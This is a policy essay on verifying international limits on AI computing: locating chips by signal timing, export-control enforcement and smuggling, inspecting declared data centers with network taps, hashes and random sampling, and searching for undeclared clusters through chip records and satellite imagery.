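If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. It is probably much closer, because light in optical fiber covers only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its answer. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there or anywhere farther away.

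A cheater can delay an answer but can't make it arrive early, so the method is harder to fool than GPS. But a late answer proves very little, since one that takes 30 milliseconds might come from China or from a Malaysian data center with a congested connection. The landmark servers also have to be close to the chips. Bangkok is only about 800 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the answer came within about 5 milliseconds. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, because another machine with a copy could answer in the chip's place.

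*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that developers could probably verify chip locations cheaply with software alone, and recommends a central register of chips. In *Tracking AI Chips*, CSET, a Georgetown University research center, also prefers signal timing backed by physical inspections. CSET expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the system's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. It wants a single body to keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and an independent party certified by BIS to run the servers.

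A chip without an outside connection can't respond to a location check. The lack of a response would be a reason to send an inspector, who might find that the chip has been smuggled away or is just broken. Even a prompt response doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Under a compute cap, location verification would help count declared chips but wouldn't show what they compute.

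### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia developed software during 2025 to verify the location of its chips. TRT World reported that December that the software uses security functions in the newest chips and times their communication with servers that Nvidia runs. It was optional at first. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States a back door. Nvidia denies that they could.

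On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers after delivery. Epoch's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the tool covers a small part of the total. Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the sales it is checking.

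The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

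The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. The department may choose signal timing, on-site audits, a company's own certification or something else. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a year is too long and that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide violations before they arrive. This is a fair criticism of the wording, though the department could still make unannounced visits.

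The bill isn't law yet. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to the bill's inclusion in the annual defense bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

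### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, by renting time on one in Malaysia over the internet. American rules generally allowed this until recently, and Epoch's estimate leaves it out. Under a rule in force since November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a certain amount of computing to companies based in China or about twenty other places.

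BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than a century to perform 10^27. The rule comes close to a limit on cluster size, though it applies only to certain customers and BIS can license exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sites networked to work as one are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings.

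BIS can't see a foreign data center's customer list, so the rule requires exporters to find out how the data center screens its customers and whether any of them ultimately have Chinese owners. If the data center can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Because a data center that stays silent loses its supply of chips, a regulator with few staff can get a lot of information this way, though some of it may be false.

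The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Nvidia immediately told its suppliers to halt server shipments while it adapted, according to Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026). Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

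Its legal basis is less secure. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a new statute to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia has urged Congress to pass such a statute.

### Did light enforcement fail?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the gray market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it, and that people will get around any single point of control. Consistent with this, Epoch's central estimate of smuggling tripled from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. BIS's penalties rose from $16 million to $324 million over the same period, but fines usually come long after the offense, so it is too early to know whether they deterred anyone.

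The controls made chips more expensive. Epoch reports that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At $25,000 a chip, that markup would have cost Chinese buyers about $6 billion to $12 billion on the 466,000 chips in Epoch's central estimate. That is a large effect for a bureau with a $191 million budget, but the markup also pays the smugglers.

The rules BIS had to enforce also kept changing. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the scheme. This left an opening for sales to Chinese companies' overseas branches, which Commerce moved to close only about a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and relented in July. A rule extending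 the Entity List to companies' affiliates lasted only weeks before BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put it on hold. These changes made it hard for exporters to know what the law was and gave smugglers reason to hope it would change again.

The known failures have fairly ordinary causes. Nobody acted in time on the mismatch between OBON's purchases and its power supply, and two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the listing. Outsiders have used public records to find smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used them to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions. More investigators and quicker decisions would have helped in all of these cases, and the analysis could have been done in a spreadsheet, without AI.

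Larger fines might help too. Peters suggested that they start at four times the value of the illegal sale. If a smuggler makes a profit of 50 to 100 percent on each successful sale, smuggling would then lose money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 11 to 20 percent. With a fine of twice the value, the chance would have to exceed 20 to 33 percent. Epoch's central guess for the detection rate is 25 percent. These thresholds don't account for prison or the smuggler's other costs, and they hold only if the government can collect the fine, which is doubtful when the culprit is a shell company or a fugitive abroad.

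More money wouldn't give BIS access to China, where selling the controlled chips is legal. If China joined a treaty and intended to comply, its own customs officers and police would also be looking for the chips. If it joined without intending to comply, foreign inspectors could have little more access than BIS has now.

The United States has never tried a well-staffed, consistent version of modest enforcement, so the smuggling record is poor evidence that it must fail. The record does show how much gets through weak enforcement. Export controls can leak and still be useful, because a rival with fewer chips falls behind. A compute cap can tolerate much less leakage. The servers allegedly diverted through Thailand amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and a single owner running them at 40 percent of full speed could reach 10^27 FLOP in under seven months.

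## Checking declared data centers

A country that joined a compute cap would have to give inspectors a list of its data centers and permission to enter them, neither of which American export officials have in China. The inspectors would then need to confirm that the listed chips are there and that nobody is using them to exceed the cap. Researchers call the owner of the chips the "prover", because it has to prove its compliance, and the party that checks the chips the "verifier".

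*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into four checks: that declared computations took place as described, that they followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the party being inspected has no hidden chips. A cheater will target whichever check is easiest to evade, so strengthening the others does little good. Inspectors can do the first three at declared sites, but the search for hidden chips mostly happens elsewhere.

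### Counting, guarding and metering

The simplest check is to count the chips. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so if the cap were that high, inspectors could simply count the chips once a year. However, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes that developers will be able to spread one training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors have to consider all of a country's chips together, and a country with a million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

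Someone has to make sure the chips stay in place between counts. Guards could watch the gates, and inspectors could supplement the data center's own security cameras with tamper-evident ones like those the IAEA uses. Inspectors could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, much as nuclear inspectors look for extra pipes.

Inspectors can learn a lot about a site from its gate. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to check that no banned missile came out, but they were not allowed inside. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history, this was difficult because the factory had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the legal SS-25, which had a similar first stage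 and traveled in a similar canister and railcar. The missiles could be told apart by the second stage, which was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters long on the SS-25.

The inspectors therefore watched the gate day and night. They could measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile and X-ray it to see the dimensions of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also pick a canister and have it opened. The Soviet Union didn't know which canister they would pick, so hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister always risked discovery. Another treaty later extended the mission, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

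The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the complexity of some instruments had led to delays. In March 1990, the Soviet Union sent three missiles out of the Votkinsk factory without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two governments still disagreed about how to operate the X-ray machine. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the factory working out new procedures. The machine was running by the end of the month.

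Guards at the gate can spot a missile, which is large and has to leave by rail, but they can't see the file a forbidden training run produces if it leaves by cable.

Power meters provide a little more information about what the chips are doing. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 125 megawatts before cooling. If the meters are accurate to 1 percent, about 1,000 chips could run undetected. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips would need nine and a half months to perform 10^25 FLOP and about 80 years to perform 10^27. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the power and time that the prover's declared jobs should have needed with what its chips used. If the chips drew more power or took longer than expected, the prover might be running something else.

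This kind of accounting works because a given set of chips has limited computing capacity. As Harack and colleagues point out, the more of that capacity a verifier can account for, the less remains for anything forbidden. But the declared jobs may be false, and a power meter can't easily reveal that. Baker and colleagues think power readings may help distinguish training from inference. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, noting that workloads are very difficult to classify reliably even when nobody is disguising them. To find out what the chips are computing, a verifier probably has to examine the data going in and out.

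### Taps, hashes and a sealed room

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, has designed a system for checking declared data centers without showing their data to the verifier. Cankaya describes it in a 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, and invites experts to find mistakes. The draft assumes two rival states that have the best hackers in the world and don't trust each other's chips. The system adds equipment to existing data centers and leaves the AI chips as they are.

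The process starts with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The prover groups its chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred and connects each pod to the outside only through cables that have taps. When the chips serve customers, the copied traffic includes the users' requests and the model's answers.

The tap's copy contains business secrets and customers' data, so the tap sends the verifier only a hash of it. A hash is a short string computed from the data. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the data. The tap signs each hash digitally, and the verifier stores it. The prover keeps the original data and can't alter it undetected, because the altered version would no longer match the hash.

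The prover also has to be sure that the verifier's tap isn't being used to spy on it. So the prover receives a copy of everything the tap sends, recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic and checks that they match. The tap doesn't report the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.

Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them. The prover has to keep all its records in order because it doesn't know which ones the verifier will choose. If the data is missing or doesn't match the hash, the prover fails.

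The challenged data goes into a sealed room in the prover's data center. The room has no ordinary network connection and might hold only three racks of servers. It contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, then reruns the computation with the model the prover says it used.

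Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, which the verifier may not trust. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of them. This computer gives the chips the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, then compares that answer with the chips' result itself. A sabotaged chip would have trouble faking a match with an answer it had never received.

Exact matches are hard to get because computers round off numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The prover therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact model, how the chips shared the work, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so Cankaya expects the record-keeping to add little overhead.

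Finally, the three sets of computers compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless the results agree. If they find no violation, the verifier learns only that the challenged hashes passed. If they find one, they might output the hashes of the suspicious data. A computer could still be set up to leak one bit of information by failing, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

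Cankaya's system depends heavily on physical security. Cameras, sensors or guards would have to monitor who enters the data center and what they touch. The only parts both sides must be able to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibers, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The prover might also try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, moving a one-terabyte model out of a pod would take about 250 years, so the prover couldn't smuggle out a secret model this way. But the same leak could carry roughly 60 tokens (word fragments) of text per second, so the prover might use a secret model that was already inside. To prevent that, the verifier could have the prover fill the pod's memory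 with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then ask for pieces of the data to check that it's there. This would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for the drives.

The design has a gap when used to enforce a cap on training. Chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, so either the tapped boundary would have to enclose the whole cluster or the taps would have to handle much faster internal cables. Cankaya's main example is a customer's request, which is far easier to isolate than a training run.

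But Cankaya wants to check much more than a cap requires, including whether people are using approved models for forbidden purposes. An enforcer of a cap would mainly need to know that the chips were used for inference or for training runs below the limit, and would also have to check that several small runs weren't stages of one large run. The draft's sample rules would have developers submit a hash of every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training). These hashes would let a verifier see whether one run started where another had stopped.

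### Other ways to check the chips

Several leading AI chips already support "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and get a signed result without either seeing the other's data. One of the two routes Harack and colleagues propose would use this feature to have the chips record what they compute. Because the feature already exists, they think this route could be rolled out quickly.

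Baker and colleagues are more skeptical of confidential computing. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government with physical possession of the chips can probably break these features too, so confidential computing seems too weak to be the only safeguard between rivals.

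The other route Harack and colleagues propose is close to Cankaya's. Devices in the network would produce hashes of the traffic, and a neutral data center, built and guarded by both sides together, would check the data behind them. The main difference is that the prover's data would have to leave the building, though in encrypted form. Cankaya would keep it inside, but then every large site might need its own sealed room, and each room is another place where secrets could leak. Cankaya leaves open which arrangement governments would find safer.

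Baker and colleagues treat taps and power sensors as separate layers of verification, either of which could work alone if fully developed. Taps between chips would capture the most information, but the hardware there is often proprietary or packaged with the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. Taps farther from the chips are easier to add but capture less.

Three more of the proposed layers depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, 85 of them as core contributors, and any of them could have exposed a violation. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small, loyal team, which will get easier as AI takes over more of the work. But an engineer who helps bypass a tap is another person who might talk, so whistleblowers also make the technical checks harder to evade.

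### How many checks are enough

Nobody can recheck everything a large data center does, but random sampling makes that unnecessary. If a share f of all workloads breaks the rules and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of workloads break the rules, the chance that a single check finds nothing is 1 − f, and the chance that all k checks find nothing is (1 − f)^k. If 1 percent of workloads break the rules, 500 checks give the verifier about a 99.3 percent chance of detection. If only 0.1 percent do, 500 checks give a 39 percent chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance.

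The total number of workloads doesn't appear in the formula, so a verifier needs no more checks for a billion workloads than for a million. The number of checks depends instead on how small a violation the verifier wants to catch. For example, a million H100s running at 40 percent of full speed perform about 1.3×10^28 FLOP a year. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP would use 8 percent of that. If each check covers an equal slice of the computing, 37 checks spread over the year would have a 95 percent chance of hitting the run. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would use only 0.08 percent, so the verifier would need about 3,800 checks for the same chance.

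Either number looks manageable. Cankaya has calculated how much computing the checks would take with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that might one day replace the sealed room. Such a proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data. For a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, one proof takes a single graphics chip about 13 minutes. A company with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times as large, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long.

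The formula assumes that every check of a violation detects it. If checks miss half of the violations they examine, 500 checks at a violation rate of 1 percent give about a 92 percent chance of detection instead of 99.3 percent. The formula also covers only workloads that leave a record. A computation that bypasses the taps has no hash, so sampling can't find it. Cankaya's design therefore also includes defenses against leaks around the taps and optional memory checks.

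### When cheating stops being worth the risk

Cankaya and Harack and colleagues both design for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea. Such a party has no reason to cheat when:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

To deter cheating, the loss from being caught has to be only slightly larger than the gain from cheating when the chance of detection is 99.3 percent, but more than two and a half times as large when the chance is 39 percent.

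These figures assume that the cheater keeps the gain even after being caught. If the verifier catches a training run early enough for someone to stop it, the cheater gains only if the run goes undetected. At a 99.3 percent chance of detection, a penalty of less than 1 percent of the gain would then be enough to deter cheating. A verifier should therefore check soon after the work is done, even though the hashes would let it wait for months.

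Covert adversaries are much easier to defend against than open attackers, who can try as often as they like. To stay hidden, a covert adversary must get past every safeguard every time. Cankaya admits that the defender's advantage is smaller than it looks, because a state could build a copy of the monitoring system and practice on it in secret until its methods were reliable.

The condition also depends on what the cheater thinks is at stake. A government convinced that a forbidden AI system would give it lasting dominance might value that gain so highly that even a 99 percent chance of detection would not deter it. The model doesn't cover a government that stops caring about secrecy. Monitoring would reveal what such a government was doing, but other parties would have to respond.

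### False alarms and who is to blame

A compliant workload can also fail a check because a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, a log is incomplete, or the checking software has a bug. Each of these failures would at first look like a possible treaty violation. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one compliant workload in 100,000 failed by accident, a million daily checks would produce ten false alarms a day, or more than 3,600 a year.

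Checking fewer workloads reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't make each alarm easier to interpret. In the example of a million H100s, a verifier looking for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP makes about 3,800 checks a year. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, an honest country will average about four alarms a year, and a country hiding such a run will average about seven, because the run adds three. But an honest country will also have seven or more alarms in about one year out of eleven, so the verifier can't tell from the count alone whether a country is hiding a run. A verifier looking for a run of 10^27 FLOP makes only 37 checks a year and would get a false alarm about once in 27 years, so a high cap is easier to police in this respect too.

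The verifier has some ways to tell errors from cheating. If a mismatch came from a fault in the checking computers, it should disappear when the check is run again. If the fault was in the original computation, the mismatch will remain. A random error should affect only one workload, while a secret training run should leave related mismatches over days or weeks. The verifier could then sample more heavily around the suspicious hashes.

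It would still need rules for what to do next. Cankaya says the two sides must agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that reliably ends in a finding of error or malice, but doesn't specify the steps. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a particular site, monitor it more strictly, demand that the cluster be paused temporarily, and finally impose partial penalties.

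If the verifier treats every glitch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war as a warning. But accepting every excuse weakens deterrence, because a prover that could pass off half its detected violations as malfunctions would halve its effective chance of being caught.

Proving a violation may not show who was responsible. A customer may have deceived the company that rented out the chips, or a company may have acted without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose that cloud companies and governments be required to report violations on their own chips or territory. Because they are closer to the evidence than a foreign verifier, their failure to report a violation would suggest that they were involved. That inference seems reasonable for a run lasting months, but a small government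 with few technical staff might honestly miss one.

### Why governments resist inspection

States have usually refused monitoring thorough enough to reassure their rivals. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main reason is a trade-off between transparency and security. For a deal to last, monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

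Their mathematical model makes this precise. Suppose a state is tempted to arm in secret. In each period its effort succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes public at once. If the effort hasn't yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. Leaving aside the discounting of future benefits, the state will keep to a deal without inspections if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is what the state would lose if the deal ended, G is what it would gain from being newly armed instead of punished, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain, so the condition resembles the one for covert adversaries. With λ at 10 percent and τ at 20 percent, a cheater's expected loss is 28 percent of S in each period. If inspections raised τ to 90 percent and changed nothing else, the expected loss would be 91 percent of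 S.

Inspections may reveal how to attack a base or whom to recruit as a spy, which weakens the inspected state if the deal fails. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without inspections. The Cold War superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside, and agreed to inspections only when these seemed unlikely to reveal much else. Inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant, for example, learned the size of the missiles but never saw the production lines.

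In the model, monitoring never produces a false alarm. Monitoring of AI computing would produce some, and each investigation of one could lead an honest state to reveal more secrets. The trade-off may therefore be somewhat worse for AI than in the model.

Cankaya's sealed room and the neutral data center are meant to avoid the trade-off between checking and exposure by limiting what the verifier receives. A verifier that receives only hashes and verdicts can learn that a workload was legal without learning what it was. If this works as planned, more checking would reveal hardly any more information, unlike more inspections of a military base.

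The prover would still face some risk of exposure. The verifier's computers in the sealed room would process the prover's models and customer data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from the room could matter. Inspectors and guards might also be spies, so the prover could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

The verifier would also know where the chips are. Baker and colleagues don't think this problem is insurmountable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues think armies may object to revealing the locations of chips they consider essential to their power. They suggest studying the use of data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify and seal before the owner moved them to a secret place. Exempting military chips would be simpler, but a government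 could then use them for forbidden training.

### What exists and what it might cost

Many of the components are on sale, but nobody has assembled them into a system that two hostile states could trust. The status of the components is roughly as follows, based on Cankaya and on Baker and colleagues.

| Part | Stage |
|---|---|
| Cameras and power meters | In everyday use |
| Network taps | On sale; the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator uses 60 devices to capture its traffic |
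| Confidential computing | Built into some AI chips; British officials tried it in a pilot safety test with Anthropic |
| Filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic | University prototype on a programmable switch |
| Exact re-computation | Shown on a 4-billion-parameter model with slow, unoptimized software |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Shown on 13-billion-parameter models |
| Memory wiping | Early experiments |
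| Tamper-resistant taps that send only hashes | Designs on paper |
| Sealed room with three sets of computers | Design on paper |
| Neutral data center | Proposal |
| Procedure for settling alarms | Not yet worked out |

Researchers differ on how long the rest would take. Harack and colleagues think rules on data center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They estimate that devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new security features inside the chips would take several years. Baker and colleagues give no date, but think the technical layers of verification will be easy to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. They think whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner.

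Costs are even less certain. Cankaya believes companies and governments will accept a system that costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. But these are targets, and many of the devices they cover don't exist yet. Harack and colleagues say the cost of their network-based route is an open question. Baker and colleagues say precise monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. One per server rack might be enough if the verifier can accept larger errors.

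## Finding undeclared chips and training runs

Network taps and power meters only work in data centers that inspectors know about. A government that wanted to break the cap could leave some chips off its declaration and train a model on them. How hard those chips would be to find depends mostly on how many there are, which depends on how high the cap is.

### How large a forbidden run would be

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the number of chips a run needs:

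chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time)

An H100 running at 40 percent of 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 days performs about 3.5×10^21 FLOP. A training run of 10^27 FLOP in that time would need about 289,000 H100s. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the site would draw about 405 megawatts.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | What might reveal it |
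|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 289,000 | 405 MW | Missing chips, satellite and infrared images, electricity records, insiders, perhaps exhaust from a gas plant |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 41 MW | Missing chips, satellite and infrared images, electricity records, insiders |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | Missing chips, insiders, perhaps electricity records |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | Insiders, or chip records with almost no gaps |

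*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify a limit on training, from 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft to 10^27 FLOP in Aguirre's proposal, so the table covers all four limits.

A cheater could use fewer chips by training for longer. Over a full year, a 10^27 run would take about 79,000 H100s and 111 megawatts, but the site would have to stay hidden more than three times as long. Newer chips also need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts of power for its computers, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by late 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. The shorter 10^27 run would need about 345 megawatts before cooling at the first ratio and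 126 at the second.

### Missing chips

TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data center, they would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, but there are hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centers, most of which have no AI chips.

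Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the untraced chips to around a million, which would be a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

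That bound is too loose to enforce even a high cap, since a million H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month. But the missing chips presumably have many owners, and Epoch didn't have the manufacturers' confidential sales records. Inspectors with those records could probably set a much tighter bound, although smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips past American export officials.

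Chip accounting doesn't always need the suspect country's consent. TSMC and its customers could share their records without asking the country where the chips ended up, but a country that makes its own AI chips, as China does, would have to let inspectors into its factories. Chip accounting can also give an early warning, because chips have to go missing before anyone can use them for undeclared training.

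Customs and bank records may also help reveal undeclared chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for countries that import more AI hardware than their declared sites could use, and having banks flag unusually large purchases. As a precedent, they cite a bank's report of suspicious transactions in the early 2010s, which exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Governments can make these checks without the suspect's consent if the records are held at home or in a friendly country. Nobody seems to have estimated how often such checks would expose a hidden cluster.

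### Cooling equipment, heat and exhaust

A large data center is easiest to recognize from above by its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s turn about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building might cover only 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have such equipment. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

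A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested how well software could find data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this one test when they say that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming nobody is hiding the building. If somebody is, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to finish a 10^27 FLOP run, but they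 could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

Epoch AI has searched on a much larger scale, combining satellite images with permits and company documents. It estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites, and most of their owners weren't hiding them, so the figure doesn't show how likely a search is to find a hidden site. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch said that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing. Still, a nonprofit has located about half of the world's AI computing using public records and satellite images, which suggests that looking for large sites takes little power over anyone.

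Large sites also take a long time to build. Those in Epoch's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Analysts who bought new satellite images every few months would have several chances to notice a site before any training began there. They would have fewer signs to look for if someone put chips into an existing building. Satellites can photograph a country without its consent. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but a country can close its airspace to them.

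Infrared images can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and electrical equipment at a resolution of 3.5 meters. But SatVu already knew where the site was, and heat from bitcoin mining looks much like heat from training an AI model.

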